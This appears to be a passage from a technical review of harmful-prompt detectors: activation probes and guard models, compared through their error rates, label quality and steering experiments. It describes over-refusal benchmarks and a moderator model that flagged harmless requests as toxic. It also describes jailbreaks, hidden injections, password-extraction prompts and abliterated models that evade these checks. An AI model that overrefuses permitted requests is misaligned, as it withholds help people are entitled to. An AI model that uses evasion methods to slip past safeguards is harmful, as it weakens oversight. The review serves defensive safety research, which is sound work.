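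The default threshold of zero has its own problem, because the even odds it stands for reflect a training set in which 44% of prompts are unsafe. If one request in a thousand is harmful, as might be true of an ordinary chatbot, a score of zero no longer means even odds. For logistic regression with accurate probabilities, the correction is to subtract a constant from every score:

ln(0.56 / 0.44) + ln(0.001 / 0.999) ≈ 0.24 − 6.91 = −6.67

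A prompt would then need an original score of about 6.7 to have even odds of being harmful. This correction assumes that harmful and harmless prompts each look the same in use as they did in training, which the OR-Bench result gives good reason to doubt. A developer therefore has to set the threshold using prompts that resemble the service's own traffic.

### Conflicting results on XSTest's safe prompts

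Wang and colleagues found that their probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts. They attribute this to trigger words, which is consistent with the false alarms on their cleaned prompts. The harmless prompts in their training data contained few alarming words, whereas those in Tsatsos's contained many.

Another possible reason is that every XSTest prompt is a question. Question form may also explain Wang and colleagues' results on HarmBench and Dolly. Testing equally short questions with no alarming words would have separated the two explanations. They also tested only the safe half of XSTest, so we can't tell whether the probes gave the unsafe half higher scores.

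Llorente-Saguer used the same 250 safe prompts and measured average AUCs well above the 0.878 to 0.931 in Tsatsos, even though Tsatsos's probes had trained on XSTest and Llorente-Saguer's had not. Directions fitted to AdvBench and Alpaca separated the safe prompts from AdvBench with an average AUC of 0.998, from HarmBench with 0.979 and from JailbreakBench with 0.975. The lowest AUC for any single model was 0.948.

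The difference lies mostly in the harmful prompts. Llorente-Saguer didn't use XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts, so the test never compares a prompt about killing a process with one about killing a person. It compares short questions that Röttger and colleagues wrote with harmful requests, mostly instructions, that other people wrote for other purposes. Any difference between the sources can raise the AUC.

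One of Llorente-Saguer's baselines suggests how much the source can help. It measures the angle between a prompt's activation and the average Alpaca activation, so no harmful example goes into it. On the Qwen3.5 chat model, it separated HarmBench from Alpaca with an AUC of only 0.690, but HarmBench from XSTest with 0.957. The figures for AdvBench were 0.625 and 0.970. A score that barely separates harmful prompts from ordinary ones has no business separating them almost perfectly from harmless prompts that sound harmful. Most likely it picks up some difference between XSTest and the other collections, such as question form. (The sign of the score was free to go either way, so XSTest may simply be further from Alpaca than the harmful prompts are.)

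This doesn't fully explain the high AUCs. On the Llama and Gemma models, the same baseline reached only 0.50 to 0.78 against XSTest, while the fitted directions still did well. Those directions were also fitted on two sets of instructions, so the training data didn't link question form to safety. They may well carry some information about harm that applies to XSTest. Scoring XSTest's own unsafe prompts with the same directions would show how much.

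### Where the labels come from

Some of the probes' errors on OR-Bench could be errors in the benchmark's labels, which Tsatsos describes as moderation decisions, not an independent standard of harm. Cui and colleagues checked their panel of three moderator models on 100 prompts. Three paid workers, one of the researchers and the panel each labelled every prompt, and the majority vote was treated as correct. The workers were 71% to 78% accurate, the researcher 94% and the panel 93%. All of these scores were raised by counting each voter's own label towards the majority.

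The three workers' agreement rate was 43%. If this means that all three gave the same label on 43% of prompts, it is exactly what we would expect from people who make mistakes independently:

0.75 × 0.78 × 0.71 + 0.25 × 0.22 × 0.29 = 0.43

The first term is the chance that all three are right, and the second that all three are wrong. If certain prompts had confused everybody, the workers would have made their mistakes on the same prompts and agreed more often overall. So the low figure may reflect carelessness or missing knowledge more than real ambiguity. Cui and colleagues make a similar argument, using the example of a question about controversial ways to get rich quickly. The workers took it to be about crime, though day trading is a good answer.

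The percentages also reveal how small the check was. They imply that 75 of the 100 prompts were safe and 25 toxic, and that the panel passed four of the 25 toxic ones. Cui and colleagues use that 16% miss rate to estimate how many toxic prompts remain in the collection. They assume that 10% of prompts are toxic before moderation:

(100 × 0.16) / (900 × 0.96 + 100 × 0.16) = 1.8%

With only 25 toxic prompts, the true miss rate could be from about 5% to 36%, which would put the result between 0.5% and 4%. Even 1.8% of 80,000 is 1,440 prompts, more than the hard subset contains. Chat models should refuse toxic prompts more often than safe ones, so choosing prompts that several models refused could have concentrated the labelling errors in the hard subset.

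A later check suggests that this didn't happen on a large scale. Two experts went through all 1,319 hard prompts and flagged 38 (2.9%) between them. On review, Cui and colleagues considered about nine to be truly debatable, such as a question about legal ways to bypass customs, which could mean joining a trusted-traveller programme. They report that the experts agreed on more than 97% of prompts, but with so few flags, agreement would be that high even if the two had never flagged the same prompt.

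Label errors on this scale can't explain the probes' false alarms. Even if 5% of the hard prompts were actually harmful and the probes flagged every one, removing them would lower the false-alarm rates from 29–42% to about 25–39%.

A different safety policy would matter more. Cui and colleagues also tried Claude 3 Opus as a moderator but rejected it as too conservative. It agreed with Llama-3-70b on 56% of prompts and with Gemini on 53%, while GPT-4-turbo agreed with each of them on more than 80%. Claude labeled a request for money-making ideas toxic because the ideas could be "morally ambiguous", although the prompt said they need not be illegal. A panel of stricter models would have labeled many of the benign prompts toxic, and some of the probes' false alarms would have counted as correct.

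Some published examples could reasonably be labelled either safe or toxic. OR-Bench labels a question about making street art "while avoiding legal consequences" as safe and one about discreet ways to have sex in public as toxic, though both may involve minor offences. A probe can match these labels only by learning this panel's own standard for what counts as toxic.

### How often annotators agree

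Human labels have a similar problem. For ToxicChat, Lin and colleagues required at least three annotators to agree on each label, and reported 96.11% agreement at a toxicity rate of 7.22%. Most of that agreement would occur by chance. Two annotators who each picked 7.22% of prompts at random would agree 86.6% of the time, because both would usually call a prompt harmless. Cohen's kappa and related measures correct for this:

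κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the 96.11% refers to pairs of annotators, kappa is about 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. That is good, but much less impressive than 96%.

The test set from *WildGuard* (2024), the project behind WildGuardMix, has lower annotator agreement. Three annotators judged each item, and kappa was 0.55 for whether the prompt was harmful. The set includes adversarial prompts, which are probably harder to judge. The researchers used the majority label and dropped items on which no two annotators agreed. They then had GPT-4 label the items and inspected those where it differed from the annotators. These steps remove some mistakes, but the final labels don't show how much the annotators disagreed.

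If half the prompts were harmful and nobody chose "unsure", chance agreement would be 50%, and a kappa of 0.55 would mean that two annotators agreed on 50% + 0.55 × 50% = 77.5% of prompts. When three annotators split two to one, two of the three pairs disagree, so about 34% of prompts would have to split the annotators to produce 22.5% disagreement overall. The average annotator would then disagree with the majority on about 11% of prompts.

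### The ceiling on accuracy

Disagreement among annotators puts a limit on the accuracy of every classifier, whether it reads text or activations. Let pᵢ be the share of annotators who would call prompt i harmful, and suppose that the label comes from one annotator picked at random. A classifier has to give one answer per prompt, and its best choice is the more popular one. The highest agreement it can expect is therefore

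ceiling = average over all prompts of max(pᵢ, 1 − pᵢ)

If 10% of prompts split annotators 70 to 30 and everyone agrees on the rest, the ceiling is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.97

No classifier can be expected to agree with that one annotator more than 97% of the time, however good its input. A reported accuracy of 96% on such data would be only one percentage point below that limit.

Using the majority label from several annotators raises the ceiling slowly. When annotators split 70 to 30 on a prompt, the majority of three matches the more popular view 78.4% of the time, which raises the ceiling from 97% to 97.8%. Using five annotators raises it to 98.4%.

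The ceiling drops quickly if a test contains mostly borderline prompts. Suppose annotators split 70 to 30 on every prompt, with the majority calling half the prompts harmful and the other half harmless. A detector's expected accuracy against one annotator's labels could then be at most 70%. The ceiling on AUC would also be 0.70. Even a detector that perfectly sorted the prompts into the two groups would rank many pairs wrongly, because some prompts in each group would carry the other group's label.

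A better detector could have scored well above the OR-Bench AUCs of 0.67 to 0.84 before reaching such a limit. The two experts' review found few disputed prompts in the hard subset, and the chat version of Llama did much better than the probe against the same labels.

The formula also assumes that the classifier can't predict who labelled a prompt or how that person differs from others. If one strict annotator labelled the whole dataset, a probe could learn that annotator's habits and exceed 97% on new prompts labelled by the same person, but do worse on prompts labelled by someone else. The same could happen with labels from models, perhaps more easily, because a moderation model may react to certain words and a probe reading a related model's activations may find a signal for that reaction. Cui and colleagues' moderators rejected a question about which stock-trading methods are illegal,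 apparently because it contained the word "illegal". The fourth step of their process is meant to correct such errors, but a probe would gain accuracy by repeating any that remained.

Probes can exceed 99% on AdvBench and Alpaca without contradicting the ceiling, partly because the labels in those datasets follow from each prompt's source, even where a careful reader might disagree.

### When the text doesn't reveal the intent

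Annotators disagree about some requests because the text doesn't show whether the person asking intends harm. Cui and colleagues cite an example from OpenAI's guidelines in which a shop owner asks what shoplifting methods to look out for. The guidelines tell the model to answer, even though a shoplifter could use the same list. An example in the OR-Bench instructions rewrites a toxic request, how to break into a house, as a plea from someone who has lost their keys. The rewritten version counts as safe, although a burglar could also send it.

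As with the toxicologist and the poisoner who ask the same question, no probe can tell the shopkeeper from the thief if both type the same words. In information theory, this limit is called the data-processing inequality:

I(intent; activations) ≤ I(intent; text)

Mutual information, I, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. The "text" includes everything the model receives, such as earlier messages and the developer's instructions. Better layers, more training data or a non-linear probe can help extract information from the activations, but none can raise this limit.

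At best, a probe can estimate what share of the people who send that text intend harm. If that share is r, any rule based on the text alone has an error rate of at least the smaller of r and 1 − r. Suppose 1,000 people ask the shoplifting question and ten of them plan to steal. A filter that lets the question through misjudges ten people, and one that blocks it misjudges 990. Because all 1,000 send the same text, a probe gives them all the same score, so its AUC for separating the ten from the others is 0.5.

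Adding context to a prompt changes the activations, but the context may be false. A probe trained on OR-Bench-style labels would learn to give a request a lower score when the user claims to own a shop, since that claim makes the request more acceptable. A thief can easily make the same claim. As people learn which claims work, the claims become less informative, and a probe that relied on them would miss more harmful requests than it did in its original test.

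This limit doesn't excuse the errors on XSTest and OR-Bench. Both collections assign one label to each text regardless of who sent it, so a classifier that had learned the labelling policy could in principle get every prompt right. A high score would show that the classifier could apply the policy, but the shoplifter would still get an answer. The guidelines that Cui and colleagues quote accept this outcome, treating such misuse as the user's responsibility and leaving it to OpenAI's usage policies, which allow the company to act against the user's account.

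## Comparisons with text classifiers when false alarms must be rare

A chatbot receives far more harmless requests than harmful ones, so a filter that blocks whatever it flags must flag no more than a very small share of the harmless ones. AUC is a poor guide to how well a probe works under that limit because it averages the true-positive rate over all false-positive rates from 0% to 100%, and the range below 1% has only a hundredth of the weight. If a probe lost half its detections in that range, its AUC would fall by no more than 0.005.

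The bell-curve model from the OR-Bench comparison gives a sense of the numbers. If the means of the two curves are d standard deviations apart, then

AUC = Φ(d / √2)

TPR at 1% false positives = Φ(d − 2.33)

To keep the false-positive rate at 1%, the threshold must be 2.33 standard deviations above the benign mean, because only 1% of benign scores lie above that point. For a rate of 0.1%, the threshold rises to 3.09 standard deviations above the mean.

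| AUC | Caught at 1% false positives | Caught at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 30% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 22% |
| 0.98 | 72% | 43% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 58% |
| 0.999 | 98% | 90% |

AUC can even point the wrong way. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, retrained a monitor that predicts refusals so that it would do well at false-positive rates below 10%. Its AUC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at a threshold meant for 10% false alarms it caught 81.1% of cases instead of 77.8%, with fewer false alarms. (The same trick aimed at 5% made detection much worse, so it isn't a dependable recipe.)

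### How many flags are right

Even 1% may be too many false alarms. Precision, the share of flags that are right, depends on the fraction q of prompts that are harmful:

precision = q × TPR / (q × TPR + (1 − q) × FPR)

Suppose 1,000 of a million prompts are harmful, and a probe catches 80% of them at a 1% false-positive rate. It flags 800 harmful prompts and 9,990 benign ones, so only 7% of its flags are right. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts, 99% of the same probe's flags would be right.

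Better detection would hardly help, since even a probe that caught all 1,000 harmful prompts would raise precision only to 9%. For half the flags to be right at 80% detection, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.08%, about one harmless prompt in 1,250. How much these false alarms matter depends on what happens to flagged prompts. Refusing 9,990 innocent users is a serious problem, but passing their prompts to a second, more careful classifier may add little expense.

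Repeated checks add to the problem. If a filter checks each message in a harmless conversation and has a false-positive rate of p per message, the chance of at least one false alarm in n messages is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

if the errors are independent. At 1% per message, a conversation of 20 messages has an 18% chance of triggering an alarm. Messages in one conversation resemble each other, so the true figure is probably lower, but as Gao points out, the error rate per message doesn't determine it.

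### Guard models on the same prompts

The main alternative to a probe is a guard model, a separate language model fine-tuned to label conversations safe or unsafe. Llorente-Saguer ran three guard models (Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and the WildGuard project's classifier) on the same 670 harmful and 750 benign prompts used to evaluate the probe. The last column gives the bell-curve formula's estimate from each AUC.

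| Classifier | Parameters of the model | AUC | Caught at 1% false positives | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe (average of 12 models) | 0.5 to 1.3 billion | 0.982 | 79.7% | 74% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 0.994 | 93.2% | 89% |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 0.998 | 99.6% | 96% |
| ShieldGemma | 9 billion | 0.939 | 30.4% | 44% |

The probe's AUC is only 0.016 below WildGuard's, but the probe missed about 136 harmful prompts while WildGuard missed about three. The probe had an advantage in this test because most of the prompts came from its training sources, AdvBench and Alpaca. But it was trained on only 200 prompts, and the guards may have been trained on some of these public benchmarks. Mishra and colleagues raise this possibility for Llama Guard 3.

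The probed models were also much smaller than the guards, which seems to explain part of the gap. On the chat versions of Qwen3.5, a probe made from the difference between class means caught 82% of harmful prompts on the 0.8-billion-parameter model, 87% at 2 billion, 91% at 4 billion and 89% at 9 billion. Reading the last token of the chat template helped about as much. There, the probe on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct caught 96.0%, slightly more than Llama Guard 3, although the probe on Qwen3.5 caught only 85.8%. Llorente-Saguer didn't test the better position on the larger models, but a probe on an 8-billion-parameter chat model might well match Llama Guard 3 on these prompts.

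ShieldGemma's poor result comes almost entirely from XSTest. With a threshold that flags 1% of Alpaca, it caught 84.5% of HarmBench, compared with the probe's 59.6%. With a threshold that flags 1% of XSTest's safe prompts, ShieldGemma caught 30.5% and the probe 76.9%. Some of the probe's lead on XSTest may come from the difference in form between XSTest's questions and HarmBench's instructions. The XSTest figures are also very noisy, because 1% of 250 prompts is only two or three. Even with all 750 benign prompts, an observed rate of 1% is compatible with a true rate from about 0.4% to 2%.

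The probe was faster than the guards, even on slower hardware. On a laptop graphics card, it added about 4 milliseconds per prompt to a model that was already running, while the guards took 50 to 90 milliseconds on a desktop card.

### Harmful requests compared with other attacks

*When Benchmarks Lie* compares a probe with Llama Guard 3 on a wider range of attacks. The probe uses activations from Llama-3.1-8B, which is the same size as Llama Guard 3, and was tested only on datasets excluded from its training. The table shows the percentage of each attack type that each classifier flagged.

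| | Probe, default threshold | Llama Guard 3 | Probe, stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 69.7 | 97.4 | 63.9 |
| Jailbreaks | 71.2 | 28.9 | 55.6 |
| Injections hidden in other material | 66.7 | 27.4 | 60.4 |
| Attempts to extract a password | 79.2 | 15.2 | 54.1 |
| Benign prompts (false positives) | 6.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The fair comparison is between the last two columns, because at its default threshold the probe had more than twice as many false alarms as Llama Guard. In those columns the probe still catches more jailbreaks, but Llama Guard's lead on harmful requests grows to 34 points. Llama Guard's makers trained it to recognise harmful content, and a prompt that tricks a chatbot into revealing a password in a game contains none. Its low scores in the jailbreak rows are therefore due more to what it was trained to detect than to its being a weaker classifier. The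 first row is the relevant one for a filter against dangerous requests.

The probe's false-positive rate also depends on which benign prompts are tested. Going by the results for individual datasets, the Enron emails produced over 60% of its false alarms at the default threshold. Without them, the rate would have been about 3.4%. It might be closer to that for a chatbot that never handles email, and much higher for an email assistant.

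The probe does much worse when false alarms must be even rarer. PromptGuard 2, a text classifier from Meta, has 86 million parameters, about a hundredth the size of the model that the probe reads. It flagged 0.4% of benign prompts. When the probe's threshold was set to flag the same share, the probe caught more harmful requests than PromptGuard 2 (45.8% against 36.7%) but far fewer jailbreaks (20.4% against 48.5%) and hidden injections (20.5% against 37.3%). The injection figures contradict the introduction to *When Benchmarks Lie*, which says that probes catch more hidden injections than PromptGuard 2 at matched false-positive rates. PromptGuard 2 also caught all of the roughly 10,000 password prompts, while the probe caught 11.5%. That perfect score may mean that PromptGuard 2 had trained on similar prompts.

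Fomin also asked Llama-3.1-8B whether each prompt was safe. At a 4.4% false-positive rate, the model's answers caught 85.8% of harmful requests, and a probe on the same model's activations caught 67.0%. The probe did better on hidden injections, catching 64.9% compared with 7.1% for the answers. The answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. In a smaller test, four wordings caught between 11% and 93% of the injections, and the one that caught 93% also flagged 91% of harmless emails from BIPIA.

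### Reworded prompts

Those tests used prompts in their original wording. Mishra and colleagues compared the detectors on their reworded prompts and included the chat model's own refusals as a baseline. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged the same share of benign prompts as the chat model refused, typically 4.5%. The table gives medians over 15 chat models. The first three detectors had 2,000 training examples per class.

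| Detector | AUC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Sentence embeddings | 0.794 | 32.7% |
| Linear probe, last token of the request | 0.809 | 31.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.811 | 39.5% |
| Jev | 0.90 | 66.8% |
| The chat model's refusals | n/a | 32.1% |

The probe ranks prompts almost exactly as well as Llama Guard 3 overall, but its detection rate is 8 percentage points lower when false alarms must be rare. It also catches no more toxic prompts than the chat model already refuses. The comparison with refusals probably makes the probe look better than it is, because Mishra and colleagues identified refusals by looking for standard phrases and so missed those worded differently.

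Only Jev, a detector from the company TypeSafe, did far better than the rest. It takes a written definition of harm and returns the probability that a prompt meets it. TypeSafe hasn't disclosed the model's size or training data, and every prompt requires a call to an outside service, so Jev can hardly compete with a probe on cost. But its results show that the prompts contain a good deal of information about harm that the probes failed to extract.

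Text classifiers also have threshold problems. Adding a persuasive justification barely changed how Llama Guard 3 ranked prompts, but the model then flagged only 11% of the requests it had flagged without one. Jev reversed its verdict on 46% of such requests.

A 1% false-positive rate on ordinary prompts does not guarantee a low rate on reworded ones. Mishra and colleagues set the probe's threshold to match the chat models' refusal rate on ordinary harmless prompts, about 1%. The probe then flagged more than 70% of the disguised harmful requests that the models had answered, but it also flagged 35% of the reworded harmless prompts. Llama Guard 3 flagged 37% of the same harmless prompts.

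### Newer guard models

Guard models have improved unevenly since 2024. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports average F1 scores for detecting harmful prompts of 89.4 for PolyGuard-Qwen-7B, 88.7 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, 88.0 for the older WildGuard and 82.5 for the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4. In *RealGuard* (2026), which uses other benchmarks, Llama Guard 4 scored slightly lower than Llama Guard 3 (65.5 against 68.8), and WildGuard scored 77.8. WildGuard's scores differ by about 10 points between the two papers, so F1 scores are only comparable within one set of benchmarks.

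F1 also doesn't show how many false alarms a classifier raises. In RealGuard's comparison, Llama Guard 3 caught 63% of the harmful prompts and WildGuard caught 90%, but their accuracy on prompts was nearly the same, at 86.5% and 87.4%. WildGuard must therefore have wrongly flagged many more harmless prompts.

*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports that its guard, LR-Guard, caught 95.5% of unsafe prompts on XSTest and flagged 4.0% of safe ones, for an F1 of 95.3. By the bell-curve formula, Tsatsos's probes, with AUCs of 0.878 to 0.931 on XSTest, would catch about 46% to 64% of unsafe prompts at that false-positive rate, though they were trained on at most 400 prompts. If one prompt in a thousand were harmful, LR-Guard's error rates would mean that 2.3% of the prompts it flagged were harmful, and its F1 would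 be 4.6.

The same comparison gives only precision, recall and F1 for two versions of a rival guard, RLShield. The number of false alarms can be calculated from these scores and the numbers of safe and unsafe prompts in XSTest. The versions have similar F1 scores, 91.5 and 93.1, but the first must have flagged 29 of the 250 safe prompts and the second only nine.

Like probes, guard models can rank prompts well but do worse once a threshold is applied. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) measures ranking by the area under the precision-recall curve. Qwen3Guard scored highest, at 94.1, against 92.7 for both WildGuard and the paper's own LLaDA-Guard, but it had the lowest F1 of the three. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard also raised more false alarms on harmless prompts that contained more words typical of injections, so probes aren't the only classifiers that rely on trigger words.

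Several 2026 papers report that classifiers on a model's activations match or beat guards by F1. Most of the winning classifiers are not linear, and some trained on data from the test's own source:

- *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) gives an attention probe on Llama-3.2-3B an F1 of 84.5 on ToxicChat, compared with 70.8 for WildGuard. The probe had trained on ToxicChat. On WildGuardMix, where WildGuard has the same kind of advantage, WildGuard scored 88.9 and a classifier using the Llama model's output scores 83.8.
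- The neural network probe of Khatri and colleagues beat WildGuard on AEGIS 2.0 (83.5 to 81.9) and lost on BeaverTails (82.7 to 84.4), after training on each dataset.
- *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a small classifier that scores a request at every token of the model's reply. It averaged 86.7 on six benchmarks, compared with 87.1 for the best guard and 86.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

SingProbe's result is the most encouraging for activation-based filters because it covers six benchmarks, so it is less likely to be due to a chance match with the training data. But the averages are F1 scores, which don't show whether the classifier would still be competitive at a 1% false-positive rate.

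### How large a classifier a probe can replace

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) made the comparison most directly aimed at low false-positive rates. They trained probes on a large Claude model to detect requests for help with biological weapons, and trained smaller Claude models as text classifiers on the same data, about 70,000 synthetic prompts. They measured the area under the curve (AUC) with the false-positive rate on a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 10%. This scale gives the range from 0.1% to 1% as much weight as the range from 1% to 10%, whereas ordinary AUC gives the lower range less than a hundredth of the total weight.

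The better probes roughly matched or slightly outperformed a text classifier that used 2% as much compute as the large model, but did worse than one that used 9%. They included a probe that took the maximum of a moving average over the token scores and one that read the activations after a question about biological harm. The pooling method made a large difference. A probe that averaged over the whole prompt did worse than even the smallest classifier, which used 0.6% as much compute as the large model.

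Retraining only the large model's last layer worked better than any of the probes and matched a classifier that uses a quarter of the large model's compute. The probes and the retrained layer both start from the large model's activations, which suggests that the linear readout limits the probes.

Human attackers had used about 2,500 of the harmful test prompts successfully, but against other classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues caution that someone attacking the probe directly might find it easier to fool. Their results also cover only one narrow subject, and detecting all kinds of harm is harder.

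### Examples from the target setting

A small amount of data from the setting where a probe will be used can help a lot. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise high-stakes conversations, in which a wrong answer could do real harm. This task differs from detecting toxic prompts, because a patient's question about a drug dose is high-stakes but benign.

Researchers trained probes to detect high-stakes conversations, using about 8,000 synthetic examples, and tested them on six datasets from other sources. The best probes had an average AUC above 0.91, similar to that of language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters prompted to make the same judgement. At a 1% false-positive rate, the probes caught about 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama when asked directly.

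Adding 32 labelled examples from the target dataset raised the average AUC from 0.91 to 0.94, and adding 256 raised it above 0.97, higher than the AUC of any of the language models. By the bell-curve formula, those three AUCs correspond to catching 33%, 45% and 63% of toxic prompts at a 1% false-positive rate. The first estimate is 10 points below the measured value, so the others are rough too.

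Some of the gain may come from learning a dataset's style and its labellers' habits, as in any test where the training and test data share a source. That helps an operator only if the examples resemble live traffic. Such examples are also hard to collect, even though few are needed. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, 256 random prompts will usually contain no harmful ones, and an operator would have to read about 128,000 prompts to find 128 harmful ones.

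Benign examples are much easier to find, and the operator needs plenty of them to set the threshold. If a threshold's true false-positive rate is α, the chance that m independent benign prompts all score below it is (1 − α)ᵐ. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than α, the operator therefore needs at least

m = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α)

benign prompts. That comes to 59 for a rate of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. With the minimum number, the threshold has to be as high as the highest-scoring benign prompt, which can cost many detections.

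For example, on the high-stakes data, Gao's monitor combining activations with word-based features had an AUC of 0.957. With thresholds meant to guarantee at most 5% and 10% false alarms, it caught 64% and 74% of high-stakes cases. Gao had only 69 benign examples for setting the thresholds and so had to set them very conservatively, which made the actual false-alarm rates 0.7% and 2.3%. The detection rates therefore understate how well the monitor would do at actual false-alarm rates of 5% and 10%.

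The guarantee also fails if live prompts differ from the examples. On AgentDojo, Gao's monitors predicted whether an AI agent would carry out an injected command. Thresholds meant to keep the false alarm rate below 10% produced rates of 19% to 20%.

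## Experiments on what the harm direction represents and on acting through it

A developer can use a probe as a filter without knowing whether the language model uses the probe's direction, as long as the error rates on realistic prompts are acceptable. Whether the model uses that direction matters more if the developer wants to change the model's behaviour by pushing its activations along it, or to keep the same probe after switching to a newer model.

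### Harmfulness and refusal

Chat models refuse most bluntly harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so the harmful prompts in common training data are nearly the same ones that the model will refuse. A probe that only predicts refusals could therefore look like a harm detector. To separate harmfulness from refusal, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied harmful prompts that a model answered and harmless prompts that it refused, using chat models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families.

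They read the activations at two positions, the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the chat template that follows it. They chose these positions because a model may stop refusing a harmful prompt when the template tokens are missing, which suggests that the refusal forms at those tokens. At each position they found the centres of the activations for refused harmful prompts and for answered harmless ones, then checked which centre each answered harmful or refused harmless prompt was closer to.

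| Prompt | At the end of the instruction | At the end of the template |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Closer to the harmful prompts | Closer to the harmless prompts |
| Harmless but refused | Closer to the harmless prompts | Closer to the harmful prompts |

Prompts cluster by their content at the end of the instruction and by what the model does next at the end of the template.

This casts some doubt on the high scores of probes that read the end of the template. Llorente-Saguer found that, at a 1% false-positive rate, such probes caught many more harmful prompts than probes at the last token of a raw prompt, but that test can't show whether they detected harm or an upcoming refusal. A refusal detector would miss the harmful prompts that the model is about to answer, the ones a filter most needs to catch. Fomin's probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught more of HarmBench but far fewer email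 injections when it read the end of the template. That would fit a refusal detector if the model rarely refuses such injections.

Another possible explanation for the grouping is that the model misjudged how harmful the exceptions were, and the activations at the end of the template reflect that mistake. To test this, Zhao and colleagues used steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs. They computed a harmfulness direction from the class averages at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction at the end of the template. The two directions are nearly perpendicular. Zhao and colleagues report a cosine of about 0.1 in Llama 2, which corresponds to an angle of about 84°.

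Adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone couldn't distinguish the directions. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question to the end of each request, asking the model to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. The model then had to use an affirmative word to report harm, whereas refusals usually use a negative one. The table shows the typical answers.

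| Request | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (when added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (when subtracted) | No |

The harmfulness direction must do more than encourage agreement, because in ordinary conversation it made the models refuse. Agreement alone could have explained why the answer about the cake changed to "Certainly". With the refusal direction, the answer about the bomb became "No". A simpler explanation than the model now considering a bomb harmless is that this direction makes words of refusal more likely whatever the question is. The answer about the cake can't help here, because it was already "No".

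Zhao and colleagues also found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal largely in place, and that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions has little effect on the harmfulness signal. Llorente-Saguer's results agree and cover more models. Volunteers have published "abliterated" versions of many chat models, with the refusal direction removed from the weights. On four of these, the AUC for harmful prompts was within 0.003 of the original model's. *HARC* (2026) builds on this separation by fine-tuning models to link the harmfulness and refusal directions, so that recognising harm leads more reliably to a refusal.

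If the harmfulness signal survives a jailbreak, a detector that uses it should catch prompts that the model fails to refuse. Latent Guard, which did poorly on Mishra and colleagues' reworded prompts, is based on this idea. Zhao and colleagues report that on Qwen2 it caught 75% of successful jailbreaks that relied on persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. In Mishra and colleagues' tests, however, persuasion damaged Latent Guard's ranking of prompts more than any other rewording did. The two findings are compatible because the 75% comes from harmful prompts alone, at a single threshold, and doesn't measure how many harmless persuasive prompts the detector would flag. On plainly worded prompts, Llorente-Saguer measured an AUC of 0.959 for Latent Guard. Even there, it caught 57.6% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate, well below the 79.7% average for the ordinary probes.

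### Two accurate directions in the same layer

Llorente-Saguer also tested whether the pooling rule changes the direction a probe finds. On four small chat models, one direction came from the maximum over the prompt's tokens and the other from the last token of the chat template, with the same prompts and layer. The two directions were 73° apart on average, yet each had an average AUC of 0.99 on its own kind of activation. The fitting methods also differed slightly, but on max-pooled activations they give directions only about 9° apart, so the pooling rule must account for most of the angle.

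A cosine of 0.29 means the two directions have little in common, but they aren't entirely unrelated. In a space with a thousand dimensions, two random directions almost always have a cosine near 0. Each direction also worked fairly well on the other's activations, with average AUCs of 0.983 and 0.940.

Suppose an activation has two numbers, with harmful prompts near (2, 2) and harmless ones near (0, 0). A probe that reads only the first number separates the classes perfectly, and so does one that reads only the second, although their directions are at right angles. Both probes would be just as accurate whether the model used the first number, the second, or neither to decide on its reply, so we can't tell from their accuracy which number, if any, the model uses.

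To see whether the two directions depend on each other, Llorente-Saguer removed one and tested detection with the other. The removal works as it did for Fomin's dataset directions, so a unit-length direction at an angle θ to the removed one keeps a length of sin θ. At 73° that is 0.96, so removing one direction hardly shortens the other. As expected, removing the last-token direction from the max-pooled activations changed the AUC of the existing max-pooled probe by at most 0.004, and that of a newly fitted one by at most 0.020. On last-token activations, the same removal lowered the AUC of a newly fitted probe by between 0.19 and 0.40. For the Llama model, it fell from 0.999 to 0.601.

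Llorente-Saguer also removed each rule's own direction from its own activations and fitted a new probe to what was left. The average AUC fell to 0.60 with max pooling and 0.78 with the last token. Llorente-Saguer concludes that each rule concentrates the harm signal in a single direction. That may be so, but arithmetic guarantees much of the fall. The direction removed is the difference between the class means, so afterwards the two classes have the same mean on the training data, and for any weights w

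w · (mean of harmful − mean of benign) = 0

No linear score can then have a higher average for harmful training prompts than for benign ones, so a new probe can use only differences in the shape of the two groups. A large drop would be likely in almost any model.

This probably also explains why accuracy fell so little when Shah and colleagues removed a probe's direction and trained a new probe. The direction they removed came from the weights of a fitted classifier, which need not point along the difference between the means, so some of that difference remained for the new probe to use.

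### Steering tests sufficiency and ablation tests necessity

Llorente-Saguer changed saved activations after the model had finished with them, which tests what a probe needs. Testing what the model needs means changing the activations while it runs. There are two standard ways of doing so, for a direction v of length one:

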